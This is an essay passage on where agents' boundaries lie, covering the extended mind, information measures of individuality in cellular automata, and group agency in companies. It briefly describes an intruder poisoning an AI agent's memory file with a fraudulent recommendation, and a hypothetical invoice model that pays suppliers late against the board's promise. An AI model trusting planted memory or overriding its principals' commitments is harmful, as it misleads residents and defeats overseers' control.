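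Four features make the notebook a good candidate for part of Otto's mind:

- Otto always has it with him and rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically trusts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers have doubts about the last condition, since people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

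All four conditions concern Otto's relation to the notebook, so we must pick out Otto before we can apply them. On the *Palau*, nobody has the central position that Otto has. The bearing takers don't work with the chart, and an officer may trust a fix without touching the hoey. The conditions can help us decide what else belongs to an agent only once we have identified that agent some other way.

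### The pencil and the internet

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse defenders of the extended mind of confusing being coupled to something with being part of it. They joke that on Clark's view, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. A nerve is coupled to the muscle it controls, but it isn't part of the muscle. Likewise, Otto may depend on his notebook without the notebook being part of his mind.

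The distinction is sound, but it damages Clark and Chalmers's argument less than the joke suggests. They argue that the notebook is part of Otto because it does the job that memory does for Inga, not merely because it is coupled to him, and they use the four conditions to say when something does that job. Adams and Aizawa reply that a rock would qualify too if Otto always carried it and trusted it. But a rock does not hold an address that Otto could use to get to 53rd Street, so it does not do the job of memory.

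Adams and Aizawa therefore need to show that doing the same job is not enough. They propose that thinking must involve *non-derived content*, meaning that doesn't depend on a convention. The words "53rd Street" have their meaning by agreement, but Inga's memory of the address needs none. Clark's counterexample is someone who solves a problem by imagining overlapping circles, whose meaning is conventional. Adams and Aizawa answer that a mental image of the circles may not get its meaning from convention, even though circles on paper do. They also require only that some of the content involved in thinking be non-derived. This requirement rules out the notebook on its own, but not the combined process of Otto reading it, because his brain supplies some non-derived content.

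Adams and Aizawa argue against the combined process on the grounds that brains and tools handle information so differently that no single science is likely to cover both. Their evidence is that brains can use language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars, while consumer electronics cannot. This evidence is out of date because computers now do all three, but they may still do them differently from brains, which is all the argument requires. Adams and Aizawa acknowledge that psychology has no settled theory of what makes a process cognitive. Piredda (2017) points out in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* that they also accept that a mind could in principle extend beyond the brain, and deny only that this actually happens.

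Another worry, known as *cognitive bloat*, is that lenient conditions would count far too much as part of a person's mind. Someone with a phone can look up almost any address as easily as Otto can. Clark and Chalmers thought that the internet would usually fail their conditions, unless a person was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Many more people fit that description now than in 1998. Requiring past acceptance would exclude pages that a person has never read, but Clark and Chalmers doubted this condition. Dropping it may make much of the internet part of the minds of people who trust their phones, while keeping it would rule out some ordinary beliefs that people picked up without noticing.

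### Stricter tests

Palermos (2013), in *Loops, Constitution, and Cognitive Extension*, traces both objections to the lack of a principled rule for when one thing is part of another. Several philosophers have looked for such a rule in mutual dependence. Markič (2017), in *Extended Cognition*, describes a second wave of the debate, which concerns systems with feedback loops. Otto affects the notebook by writing in it, and his notes later affect him. A printed guidebook would affect Otto without being affected by him, so by this rule it would not count as part of the system.

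However, a feedback loop alone can't make one thing part of another. In the equations of Barandiaran and colleagues, every agent is in such a loop with its environment, as a thermostat is with its room. If the loop were enough, no agent would have an environment. Kirchhoff (2017), in *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension*, argues that continuous two-way influence can make an outside factor a genuine part of thinking "in the right circumstances", but it is hard to say what those circumstances are.

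A related test, *mutual manipulability*, requires that changing a part changes how the whole does a particular job, and that setting the whole to work changes the part. *Toward a Mechanistic Account of Extended Cognition* reports Kaplan's proposal to use such tests to settle where cognitive systems end. On the *Palau*, a bent hoey would spoil the fixes, and taking a fix moves the hoey's arm, so the hoey counts as a part. Moving a lighthouse would also spoil the fixes, but taking a fix does nothing to the lighthouse, so Hutchins could answer Latour that the lighthouse is not a part.

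The test gives a less convincing result for the gyrocompass, which keeps pointing north whether or not anyone takes a fix. On a strict reading, the gyrocompass is not a part, even though losing it threw the whole team into confusion. The result also depends on the job, so someone has to name the job before applying the test. The ship's engine, for example, contributes little to plotting a position but a great deal to reaching the dock.

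In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not the Fred Adams who wrote about the pencil) and Maher deny that the main argument for the extended mind confuses being coupled to a system with being part of it. But in their view, thinking spreads across a coupled system only if the whole system takes responsibility for what its symbols mean. The navigation team seems a good candidate, since its members treat a large triangle as a mistake they must correct. Otto and his notebook would be a weaker candidate if he never checked or corrected an entry.

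Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, questions whether we need to extend the mind at all. He defends *embedded cognition*, the view that people think inside their heads but rely heavily on their surroundings. Someone doing a jigsaw turns the pieces by hand because this is easier than imagining them turned, but the pieces don't become part of the player's mind. Likewise, Otto uses his notebook and the navigators use their chart, but these tools aren't parts of their minds.

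Taking the notebook away would not settle whether it is part of Otto's mind, because both sides expect him to get lost without it. They differ over how to describe what happened to him. If a thief changes the address in the notebook to 51st Street, the embedded view is that the thief has misinformed Otto, while the extended view is that the thief has tampered with his memory. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person.

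### From one person to a group

Another person can also serve as part of someone's memory, as Otto's notebook does. Clark and Chalmers mention the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names and relied on his wife to recognise people for him in crowded hotel lobbies. The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen extended the idea, arguing that if a notebook can hold part of one person's memory, so can a spouse, and that a couple who rely on each other in this way may have a memory that belongs to the pair. This would make the couple a candidate for a collective mind, whereas Otto and his notebook make up only one person's mind.

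The philosopher Bryce Huebner is more cautious about crediting groups with minds. One of his rules is not to do so when the group's behaviour results from a structure that exists to carry out the intentions of a few powerful or intelligent people. The navy designed the *Palau*'s routine to serve the ship's officers, so on an ordinary day the team looks like a poor candidate for a mind. It looks better after a gyrocompass failure, because nobody designed the new division of labour, but the sailors were still trying to do what their officers wanted.

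### An AI agent with a memory file

A hypothetical AI agent arranges repairs for a block of flats. It runs on a language model that remembers nothing between sessions, and it uses a web search tool to find tradespeople. It keeps notes on past jobs in a memory file, which the scaffold shows to the model at the start of each session. It also reads and edits a bookings database that it shares with the caretaker and several other AI agents. Applying the conditions to the search tool, the memory file and the database gives different results.

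| Condition | Search tool | Memory file | Shared database |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always available and regularly consulted | Available, but consulted only for unfamiliar jobs | Yes | Yes |
| Easily accessed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automatically trusted | No, the agent compares several pages | Yes | Yes |
| Previously endorsed | No | Yes | Only the agent's own entries |
| Two-way influence | No, the agent reads web pages but doesn't change them | Yes | Yes |
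| Mutual manipulability, for the job of booking repairs | Yes for the tool, no for the web pages | Yes | Yes |
| The whole system takes responsibility for errors | No | Yes, if the agent corrects its notes | Only if the whole includes the caretaker and the other agents |
| Non-derived content | No | No | No |
| Embedded cognition | Used by the model | Used by the model | Used by the model |

The memory file qualifies under every condition except the last two. Requiring non-derived content would exclude all three items, since each holds text whose meaning depends on convention. If the model's internal states get their meaning only from the human text it learned from, this requirement might exclude the model too, which would leave no thinker for the memory file to be part of.

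Counting the memory file as part of the agent changes the agent's apparent goal. Suppose the model books the cheapest plumber unless its notes advise otherwise, and the file says that residents complained about the cheapest one, so the agent pays more for another. An observer who excludes the file will say that the model's goal is low prices and that it is following an instruction from its surroundings, while one who includes the file will say that the agent's goal is to avoid complaints. Two instances of the same model with different files would behave differently, like Otto and his twin.

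The file also lets the agent persist. If a plumber fails to turn up on Monday, the agent makes a note, and on Tuesday it reads the note and calls someone else. Without the file, the model would start Tuesday with no record that the boiler was broken. On the embedded view, the model picks up its goal from its surroundings every morning. That description is possible, but then nothing inside the boundary keeps trying from one day to the next to get the boiler repaired. For an observer who wants to know whether the boiler will be repaired this week, the model and its file are a more useful unit than the model alone.

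An intruder can also mislead the agent by adding a note to the file. If the note recommends a fraudulent plumber, the agent will trust it like any other note, although the agent never endorsed it. Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had put in his notebook, and deliberately left the question open. If past endorsement is necessary for belief, the false note is not one of the agent's beliefs. An engineer trying to predict the next booking should still include the note, because the agent acts on it.

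The shared database is harder to place because the reasoning that would make it part of the repair agent would also make it part of other agents, such as the one that schedules the cleaners. Those two agents would then overlap, and a wrong entry by one would be a fault inside both. An observer could avoid the overlap by drawing one boundary around the database, all the agents that use it and the caretaker, much as Hutchins drew one around the bridge. But that boundary would also include agents that have nothing in common except the database, such as one that books plumbers and one that only counts bookings for the annual accounts. The sailors on the *Palau* shared a chart, but they were also working on the same fix.

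## Patterns in a cellular automaton: finding the boundary from data

Hutchins already knew what job the sailors on the *Palau* were doing, so he could ask which people and instruments took part in it. With a large set of AI agents, we may not know what the job is, or whether there is one. An investigator would then want to find the boundary from the data, without first deciding what any component is for.

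A cellular automaton is a simple setting for trying to find a boundary from data. It is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, such as live or dead. At every step, all the cells update at once by the same rule, based only on each cell's current state and those of its neighbours. In the best-known example, the Game of Life, five live cells can form a glider, a shape that reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. Anyone watching will see the glider as a single object, although it soon consists of entirely different cells. No skin, contract or job title marks which cells belong to it, so anyone drawing its boundary must rely on the cells' changing states.

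Biehl worked with a class of systems that includes cellular automata because their laws are the same everywhere, whether or not an agent is present. He also points out that many methods pick out structures at one moment and then try to match them with the structures at the next. If two gliders collide and one comes out, these methods cannot determine which of the two it is, or whether it is new.

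### Autonomy and closure

In *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a way to find boundaries from measurements alone. They were thinking of biology, where people disagree about whether ant colonies and viruses are individuals, and they wanted a procedure that would work on another planet without knowing what life there looked like. They proposed that an individual carries information from its past into its future, so its present state predicts its next one well.

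They measure uncertainty by *entropy*:

H(S) = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s)

The sum runs over the possible states s, and P(s) is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. *Mutual information* is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(S; R) = H(S) + H(R) − H(S, R)

Two separate flips of a fair coin have a joint entropy of 2 bits, so their mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits. A coin flip and a photograph of the result have a joint entropy of 1 bit, so their mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

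Now let S be the state of the system, S′ its state one step later, and E the state of the environment. *Autonomy* and *non-closure* are

A* = I(S′; S)

nC = I(S′; E | S)

Autonomy is how much we can predict about the system's next state from its present one. Non-closure is how much the environment adds to that prediction once we know the system's present state (the vertical bar means "given"). If non-closure is zero, the environment may still affect the system, but only in ways we can already predict from the system's own state.

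To find a boundary, the investigator starts with a few variables and moves others from the environment into the system. If autonomy rises and non-closure falls, the added variables probably belonged inside. If autonomy doesn't rise, they were unnecessary. The individual is the set at which autonomy stops rising.

The procedure can miss the variables that a goal-directed system controls best, because autonomy can never exceed the entropy of the system's next state. A thermostat that held its room at exactly 20 degrees would make the temperature constant. A constant has no entropy, so including the temperature would add nothing to the system's autonomy.

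### How the procedure merges strangers

Suppose X and Y are bits that start with random values and swap them at every step, while Z is a fresh coin toss each time. X alone has an autonomy of 0 and a non-closure of 1 bit, because its next value is Y's current value, and Y is in the environment. X and Y together have an autonomy of 2 bits and a non-closure of 0. Nothing predicts a fresh toss, so adding Z changes neither figure, and the procedure correctly stops at the pair.

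We can add a second pair of bits, V and W, which swap values with each other but have no connection to X and Y. All four bits together have an autonomy of 4, because their present values fully determine their next ones. If the investigator adds V and W to X and Y at the same time, autonomy rises from 2 to 4 and the procedure merges the two unconnected pairs.

Adding one bit at a time avoids this mistake, because adding V without W leaves the autonomy of X and Y at 2. But the result depends on where the search begins and which bit it tries first. A search that starts with X and tries V before Y finds no rise in autonomy and may stop at X. A search that starts with X and V has an autonomy of 0 and a non-closure of 2. Adding Y changes these to 2 and 1, and then adding W changes them to 4 and 0. Autonomy rises and non-closure falls at every step, as the procedure requires, but the search still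 merges the two pairs into one individual.

The cause is a result that Krakauer and colleagues prove themselves. If the investigator adds variables D to a system S, the new autonomy is

A*(S and D) = A*(S) + I(D′; S | S′) + I(S′, D′; D | S)

Neither of the added terms can be negative, so autonomy never falls as the system grows. If we add a second individual's limbs to the system, the formula also measures how well the limbs can be predicted, and their own states may predict them well. The 2014 paper suggests that an organism's boundary will be apparent because adding those limbs would probably not improve our prediction of the first individual. That is true of the first individual, but the formula measures prediction of the whole enlarged system.

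The journal version, *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020), acknowledges that autonomy cannot fix precise boundaries unless the investigator also penalises size. But a size penalty cannot distinguish the two unconnected pairs from a ring of four bits in which each bit copies its neighbour at every step. Both have four members and an autonomy of 4 bits, so under any penalty that depends only on size, either both qualify or neither does.

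A better fix is to subtract the autonomy that the parts have separately. The pair has 2 bits and its members have none, so 2 bits belong only to the pair as a whole. The two pairs together have 4 bits, but each pair already has 2, which leaves 0. The investigator must try every way of splitting the group and keep the lowest result, because splitting the two pairs into single bits would hide that the pairs are separate. Biehl's own measure guards against the same error by taking the minimum over all possible splits. The ring passes because its lowest result is 2 bits.

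| Group | Autonomy (bits) | Non-closure (bits) | Autonomy per member | Left after subtracting the parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 0 | 1 | 0 | Not applicable |
| X and Y | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| X, Y and the coin Z | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| X, Y, V and W | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ring of four | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* (Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw in subtraction, which can give a negative result if the parts are highly correlated. Two bits that start with the same random value and keep it for ever have an autonomy of 1 bit each but only 1 bit together, so subtraction gives 1 − 2 = −1. The paper corrects this by adding back the smallest amount of information any part carries about the next state of any part, including itself. For these two bits the correction is 1, so the result is 0.

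The paper's main result uses autonomy divided by the number of members. It comes from a simulated ecosystem in which 1,024 possible species help or harm one another, with 10,000 runs at each mutation rate. At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species had more autonomy per species than single species did. At higher rates, just below the point where no stable populations survived, single species scored highest. When every interaction had the same strength, no group larger than two stood out, which is good evidence that the structure of the interactions produced the larger groups. But dividing by size leaves X and Y tied with all four strangers, so this score is better for detecting that species depend on one another than for finding where a group ends.

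Trying every split also takes a lot of computation. Ten components can be divided into two groups in 511 ways, before counting divisions into three or more. A finer analysis would separate the information that only one component has, the information that several share, and the information that exists only in the combination. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, note that the full analysis becomes intractable at six variables. Markov blankets, layers of variables that screen a system's inside from its outside, offer another statistical criterion. However, *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) describes finding them as NP-hard even in systems that don't change, which means nobody knows a fast method for large ones.

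### False collectives produced by searching

The swapping bits have known probabilities. With real data, an investigator has to estimate them, and some groups will look like collectives by luck.

Ten components can form 1,013 groups of two or more, which is the 1,024 possible combinations minus the empty group and the ten single components. (*A coarse-graining account of individuality* gives a formula that yields 1,022, because it counts every way to divide the components into a system and an environment, including systems with one member.) Suppose the ten components are unconnected, and the investigator uses a test that wrongly passes 5 per cent of unconnected groups. On average, about 51 groups will pass. With twenty components, there are more than a million groups, and about 52,000 will pass.

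These false collectives can also seem to confirm one another. If two components happen to rise and fall together in the log, many of the larger groups that contain both will pass as well. The investigator may mistake this one coincidence for several separate findings.

Short logs make the problem worse. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, warns that estimates of information from small samples are biased upwards, and that the bias grows with the number of components. Eight bits have 256 possible joint states. If all are equally likely, a log of 100 steps will contain about 83 of them, most only once. A state that appears once has only one successor in the log, so it seems to predict that successor perfectly, even if all eight bits are coin tosses.

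Running the same search on scrambled data shows how many candidates could appear by chance. In *Which Structures Carry Information?*, Van der Wijngaart simulated a small world where programs copy themselves, mutate and multiply, then searched it for structures that carry hereditary information. The structural part of the search found 10 to 14 types of program instruction that seemed to carry it. When he assigned the labels at random but kept the history of causes, the search still found 2 to 5. The real data therefore contained more candidates than chance would produce, but finding only a few would not have been evidence of hereditary information.

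An investigator can also choose the candidate groups in advance, which might come from an organisation chart or a list of which agents share a memory file. Testing five groups instead of 1,013 reduces the expected number of false passes from 51 to 0.25. But a real collective may not match any of the chosen groups, and agents that secretly cooperate are unlikely to belong to a team that somebody has already named.

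An investigator can still search widely by holding back some data for testing. Of the 51 groups that pass by luck on the first half of a log, two or three should also pass on the second half, if the two halves are independent. A third set of data would usually remove those too. Van der Wijngaart went further and wrote down his whole analysis plan before running 40 new simulations. Programs reproduced in 39 of them, and the search found a candidate family of information carriers in all 39. But his overall five-part test failed in two runs because of how he had defined the correct answer. Without the written plan, he could easily have changed the definition and reported a complete success.

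Testing on held-out data removes coincidences but not every bad boundary. The two pairs of strangers will have an autonomy of 4 bits in every new dataset, because each pair really does predict itself. Similarly, two AI agents that a timer starts at nine each morning will stay correlated as long as the timer works. Subtracting the parts fixes the first problem, but the agents' link to the timer can be detected only if the log includes the timer.

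### Charging for complicated boundaries

The third remedy is to demand stronger evidence for groups that are harder to describe. Suppose the investigator writes each description in a fixed code, in which no description is the beginning of another, and a group's description takes L bits. The group passes only if its result would occur by chance with a probability below

0.05 × 2^(−L)

A property of such codes guarantees that these thresholds add up to no more than 0.05. The chance of one or more false passes is therefore at most 5 per cent, however many groups the investigator tries. If "every agent that can edit the payments database" takes 3 bits to describe, its threshold is about 0.6 per cent. An arbitrary list that takes 12 bits has a threshold of about 0.001 per cent, so it needs much stronger evidence to pass.

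The length of a description depends on the language, though. The absurd collective in the umbrella shop was "the ordering model and the customers who bought umbrellas on wet days". That description is long in English, but anyone could coin a single word for the group, and the description would then be as short as "team".

In 1983 the philosopher David Lewis distinguished natural classes from arbitrary ones. Any things at all form a class, even the Moon and a teapot, and most classes are arbitrary in this way. The members of a natural class, such as electrons, resemble one another in ways that matter to what they do. Lewis used the distinction to solve a similar problem about laws of nature. He thought that laws belong to the theory that best combines simplicity and strength, but he saw that a suitably invented word could make any theory simple. He therefore judged simplicity in a language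 whose basic words stand for natural classes.

Naturalness comes in degrees for Lewis, and the most natural classes are those of fundamental physics. Departments and teams of AI agents are far less natural, so the investigator needs words that are natural enough for the purpose. Job titles are a poor choice, because agents with the same title may never affect each other. Words for causal links, such as "sends messages to" or "edits the memory of", are better. Agents scattered across five departments can have a short description in those terms if they all take instructions from the same agent. The investigator has to fix the vocabulary before looking at the results, because otherwise they could invent a word that gives their preferred group a short description.

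### Exact copies and short programs

Doubrovinski's *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) tries to derive the description from the dynamics themselves. Doubrovinski proposed the main ideas and directed the work, and Anthropic's model Claude formulated the definitions, proved the theorems and wrote the text.

The paper begins with exact copies. If a cellular automaton contains two identical patterns, their contents cannot show whether they are two individuals or one individual in two places. Riedl and Rosas make a related point about groups, that perfectly synchronised or cloned parts only repeat one another's information. Two copies are distinct because changing one need not change the other, as with two instances of an AI model that have identical weights but separate tasks.

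Doubrovinski proves that observation alone can't determine the boundary. He describes two automata in which every cell holds two bits. In the first, nothing ever changes. In the second, the first bit of each cell stays put, while the second bit moves one cell to the right at every step. Both start with the same pattern at two places in the first bits and with zeros in all the second bits. Moving zeros has no visible effect, so the two histories are identical. But if someone writes new values into both bits of the cells in the left-hand copy, those values stay there in the first automaton, while in the second automaton the new second bits travel to the right-hand copy. Any method that uses only the history must therefore give the same result for both automata.

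The investigator also has to measure how much of a change reaches later cells, not only whether it affects them. In another pair of automata, a pattern moves to the right, and changing any cell affects the same later cells in both. However, one automaton carries each change forward intact, while the other reduces every cell to a single bit and destroys the rest of its information.

Doubrovinski therefore says that one region transmits to a later region, at a level of k bits, if two things hold:

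- A program of at most k bits can locate the later region, given the rule, the two times, the first region, and the state of everything outside the first region.
- For at least three-quarters of the patterns that someone could write into the first region, a program of at most k bits can work out which pattern it was, given the same information and the contents of the later region.

Two regions are separated if, for at least three-quarters of the patterns, the later region carries at most k bits of information about what someone wrote into the earlier one. Unless the regions are very small, transmission and separation can't both hold.

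The condition that a short program can locate the region penalizes complicated boundaries. It excludes regions that an investigator has assembled cell by cell from wherever the information ended up. Specifying 16 scattered cells out of 1,000 takes about 115 bits, whereas "the same square, ten cells to the east" takes only a few. The condition does not exclude regions that are simple but far too large, such as the whole grid, so Doubrovinski also requires a descendant to be nearly as small as possible. A region made from the eastern half of one copy and the western half of another would still qualify, because it is easy to describe, has the right size and contains all the information in the original. He rules it out by requiring a descendant to be connected, so that it cannot be divided into two parts with no direct influence on each other.

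The main theorem concerns the parity rule, under which each cell becomes 1 if an odd number of its four nearest neighbours are 1, and 0 otherwise. A single 1 in an empty grid turns into four, one on each side of where it was. A step later, the cells on the diagonals each have two neighbours that are 1 and the centre has four, so they are all 0. This leaves four single 1s, each two cells from the centre.

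Doubrovinski shows that something similar happens to any square pattern with sides of q cells. Four regions of the same size move outwards, one in each direction, and each always contains enough information to reconstruct the original. They are separate individuals by step q at the latest, because changing one no longer affects the others. At every step that is a power of two, from q onwards, they hold exact copies of the original. A square with sides of 4 cells has divided by step 4, and there are exact copies at steps 4, 8, 16 and so on. The division shows up over a range of about q² values of k, where q² is the number of bits in the square, so it doesn't depend on a precise choice of threshold.

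A further theorem shows that the conditions identify these four regions without anyone specifying them in advance. At times that are large enough powers of two, every descendant overlaps exactly one of the four regions and has nearly all the cells it needs there. At other times, the search can find additional regions, and Doubrovinski has not proved that it would always count four individuals.

These theorems take the original square as given. Doubrovinski can avoid choosing it by considering every possible starting region, but this produces regions within regions and leaves open whether nested agents can all count. He tests whether a region has its own boundary by checking whether changes inside it carry forward while changes just outside it stay out. Under the parity rule, this test gives the same result for every square of a given size, including an empty one. He suggests that a rule with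 self-repairing membranes would give a more useful answer, much as Barandiaran and colleagues say of living cells, but he has not yet built one.

The theory is also hard to apply to a small group of AI agents. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and Doubrovinski's results hold only up to a constant that covers the difference between languages. The constant matters little for a pattern of a million cells, but with ten components, 10 bits are enough to pick out any of the 1,013 possible groups of two or more. The constant could easily be larger than that, and then the short-program condition would exclude nothing. Someone studying ten agents therefore still has to choose a language, as Lewis would have expected.

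### What the methods need from logs of AI systems

We can use a log to find boundaries only between the things it records. As Krakauer said when the Santa Fe Institute reported on the 2020 paper, what we find depends on what the observer can see. Most logs of AI systems include the agents' messages and tool calls but not, for example, the conversation in which a manager decided to change the budget.

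Even a complete log of the umbrella shop, manager included, would not be enough if it covered a year in which the supplier's price never changed. The budget would be £300 every week, so it would have no entropy, and including the manager would add nothing to the group's autonomy. A search of this log would put her outside the boundary, and the remaining group would seem to aim at full shelves. Only a log that includes the price rise, or an experiment that imitates one, can show what she contributes.

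The time between log entries matters just as much. If a log records X and Y only at every second step, the bits have swapped twice between entries and each has returned to its earlier value. Each bit then predicts its own next entry perfectly, so nothing is left after subtracting what the bits predict individually, and the analysis misses the pair. AI agents may exchange messages within seconds while their managers step in once a week, so no single interval will suit both. An investigator would need exact times for every event and would have to repeat the analysis at several intervals.

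A single run can also mislead. If X starts at 0 and Y at 1, X alternates between 0 and 1, and someone who sees only this run will conclude that X's past alone predicts its next value. The dependence on Y appears only over many runs with different starting values. Rajpal and colleagues used 10,000 runs partly because their ecosystem kept changing, so they could not treat one long history as repeated runs. Few companies run the same group of agents on the same task that many times.

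Agents also produce text, which has to be converted into something countable. Even if each of ten agents is always in one of two states, there are 1,024 joint states and more than a million possible steps from one to the next. In Riedl's experiment, language-model agents worked in groups of ten. Each agent guessed a number, and the group's ten guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and were told only "too high" or "too low". To keep the analysis manageable, Riedl reduced each guess to one of two levels and studied pairs and triples of agents instead of all ten at once. Riedl then compared the results with shuffled data. Some shuffles mixed up which agent had made which guess, and others moved the agents' histories out of step with one another.

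The groups carried information about their future that no single agent had. The agents coordinated little towards the target when they had plain instructions, but they did coordinate when Riedl gave them personalities and told them to think about what the others might do. This is good evidence that ten particular agents can be more than a collection, but it does not show that the boundary belongs around those ten, because Riedl chose the group before the test. The agents could not communicate, so they influenced one another only through the program that added up the guesses and announced the result. An investigator looking for the whole mechanism would have good reason to include that program.

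An investigator has to intervene to separate copies or to tell a real link from a shared timer. Van der Wijngaart could do this because his simulator kept a complete record of every step. He put one program in another's place at birth, replayed the history with the same random numbers, and checked how long the organism took to divide. In 96.2 per cent of 30,422 swaps in the new simulations, the division time matched the inserted program.

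Replaying AI agents in this way would require the exact version of each model, everything in its context and memory, the results of every tool call, and the random numbers that selected its words. Even then, a changed agent might send a website a request that wasn't made in the original run, and the log wouldn't contain the response. People cannot be replayed. The owner of the umbrella shop can't return the manager to the Monday before the price doubled, but he can run a drill in which the supplier quotes £12 and see whether she cuts the budget.

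## A company, its staff and its contractors: who belongs to a group agent

The AI agents that share the caretaker's database may have nothing else in common, whereas a company's staff share an employer, a budget and a board of directors whose decisions bind them all. Many philosophers hold that a company can be a *group agent*, a collective that has goals and beliefs of its own and acts on them. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the best-known version of this view in *Group Agency* (2011), and List applied it to swarms of AI agents in 2026.

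### How a company can have a view of its own

List and Pettit start from a small robot that moves around a table setting fallen cylinders upright. It has a record of where the cylinders are, a goal that they should be standing, and a way of using the record to achieve the goal. Anything with these three features is an agent, provided that its beliefs mostly fit the facts and one another, and that it usually does what its beliefs and goals require. A group is an agent if its members have organised themselves, or someone has organised them, so that the group as a whole meets these conditions.

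Many groups are not agents. Pettit (2014), in *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent*, excludes a generation, because saying that a generation gave up its parents' religion only sums up what many individuals did separately. He also excludes strangers on a beach who cooperate to rescue a swimmer. They share a goal and act together, but Pettit requires a group agent to pursue its goals across varied situations, and nobody could predict what these strangers would do together next. This case is less clear-cut, though, because the strangers can move along the shore and lengthen their human chain if the swimmer drifts, so for ten minutes they are goal-directed in a narrow way.

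A company has to deal with a much wider range of situations, and its decisions have to fit together. Suppose a company makes bicycles and has three directors, Asha, Ben and Cara. They have agreed to open a shop in Leeds if, and only if, there is enough demand and the rent is affordable.

| | Enough demand? | Affordable rent? | Open the shop? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asha | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
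| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent. But if the board adopts the majority view on each question, it will hold that both conditions are met and that the shop should stay closed, which contradicts its own rule.

List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that the problem is not limited to majority voting. For a board of three directors, the proof uses three statements: there is enough demand, the rent is affordable, and at least one of those two statements is false. Suppose exactly two directors accept each statement. If the board gives every director equal weight and treats every statement alike, it must reach the same verdict on all three. Accepting all three is contradictory. So is rejecting all three, because the board would then hold that demand is too low, that the rent is too high, and that both conditions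 are met. Therefore, no procedure can handle every combination of opinions, weigh people equally, treat statements alike, and always produce complete and consistent answers.

The board has to give something up, and one option is to vote only on the conditions and let those results decide whether to open the shop. The company then opens it, although two of its three directors think it should not. If the board adds a third condition, enough trained staff, the company can even open a shop that no director supports. This happens if Asha doubts only the demand, Ben only the rent and Cara only the staff, because each condition then passes by two votes to one.

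This is the main reason List and Pettit give for saying that a group's view can differ from its members' views. We can't work out the company's view on the shop from the directors' views on the shop, but we can work it out from their votes on the conditions and the rule for combining those votes. The company's view therefore still depends on the directors, but the example shows that the rule matters as much as they do.

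Directors can also vote tactically. In the original case, Ben can block the shop by pretending to doubt the demand, because that condition would then fail by two votes to one. The minutes would record that the company believes demand is too low, although two of its three directors believe the opposite. To predict the company's next decision, studying Ben would be more useful than reading the minutes. How far a company has beliefs of its own may thus depend on how honestly its directors vote.

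### Whose votes and whose actions

The voting example also starts from a given list of voters. If two employees who doubted the demand joined the board, it would reject that condition by three votes to two. List and Pettit hold that a group agent can survive changes in membership, and that observers can identify it over time by how its beliefs and desires evolve. But the company's beliefs come from counting votes, so someone must already have decided whose votes to count.

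Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds a similar circle in how a group forms. Pettit holds that a set of people becomes an agent by undertaking to reason as a group, but it is hard to see how the set could do this unless it were already an agent. The founders of the bicycle company could avoid the circle by each signing the same document as individuals, although somebody would still have to choose whom to invite.

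Deciding whose actions count matters just as much. Suppose the board promises to pay suppliers within 30 days. An AI model approves the invoices and schedules the payments, and the outside firm that supplies the software has set it to earn as much interest as possible on the company's cash. The model pays every invoice on day 60. Invoices total £200,000 a month, so the company always holds about £200,000 more than if it paid on time, which earns £10,000 a year at 5 per cent interest.

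If the model is part of the company, the company seems to be pursuing the interest, whatever its directors promise. If the model is outside, the company seems to be trying to pay on time but failing because of faulty equipment. The directors' reaction when they find out will be good evidence of what they want, but it will not settle what the company was doing in the months before anyone noticed.

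### Four rules for membership

The candidates for membership, besides the directors and the invoice model, are the employees, the shareholders, the agency staff who pack bicycles before Christmas, the software supplier, and a subsidiary that runs repair shops. Open Casebook's *Corporations*, a law textbook, lists three parties in nearly all corporations: the officers, the board of directors and the shareholders. This list covers those who take part in managing a corporation and leaves out most of the people who work there.

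*Authorisation* is one possible rule. List and Pettit distinguish authorising a group, by accepting that it speaks or acts for you, from playing an active part in what it does. In a company, different people often do these two things. Shareholders typically appoint the directors but, as Open Casebook explains, do not manage the business. Employees act in the company's name every day, as does the invoice model whenever it pays a bill, but few employees have been asked whether the company speaks for them.

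If only people who authorise what a company does count as its members, it could have very few. *Fallacies of Corporate Analysis* (2020) discusses who is speaking when a company buys an advertisement attacking a political candidate. Customers and employees typically have no say in the advertisement, and it is unrealistic to say that the shareholders are speaking. By this rule, the company that speaks may consist of little more than its senior managers.

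Another approach is to define members by the roles they occupy in a structure. Ritchie's *What are groups?* describes a group as a structure in which every functionally defined place is filled. This explains why the company survives when one packer replaces another. The agency packers belong if the place is defined as "packs bicycles", but not if it is defined as "employee who packs bicycles". Taken literally, the definition implies that the company would cease to exist whenever its finance director resigned, until someone filled the post.

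Lasagni (2024), in *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change*, develops Ritchie's view and adds that some structures require particular people. For example, a firm might end under its partnership agreement when a named founder leaves. Replacing that founder would then have a quite different effect from replacing a packer, although both are changes of membership.

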